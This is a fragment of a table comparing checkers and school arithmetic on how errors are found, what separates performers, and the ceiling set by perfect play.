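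| Checkers | A database can identify endgame mistakes | Difficult positions separate fallible players | Can't improve the result of perfect play | A draw | Some perfect moves set better traps |
| School arithmetic | Mostly slips, or misprints in the key | Longer sums separate people | Helps only until every answer is right | Every sum has one right answer | Speed differs |
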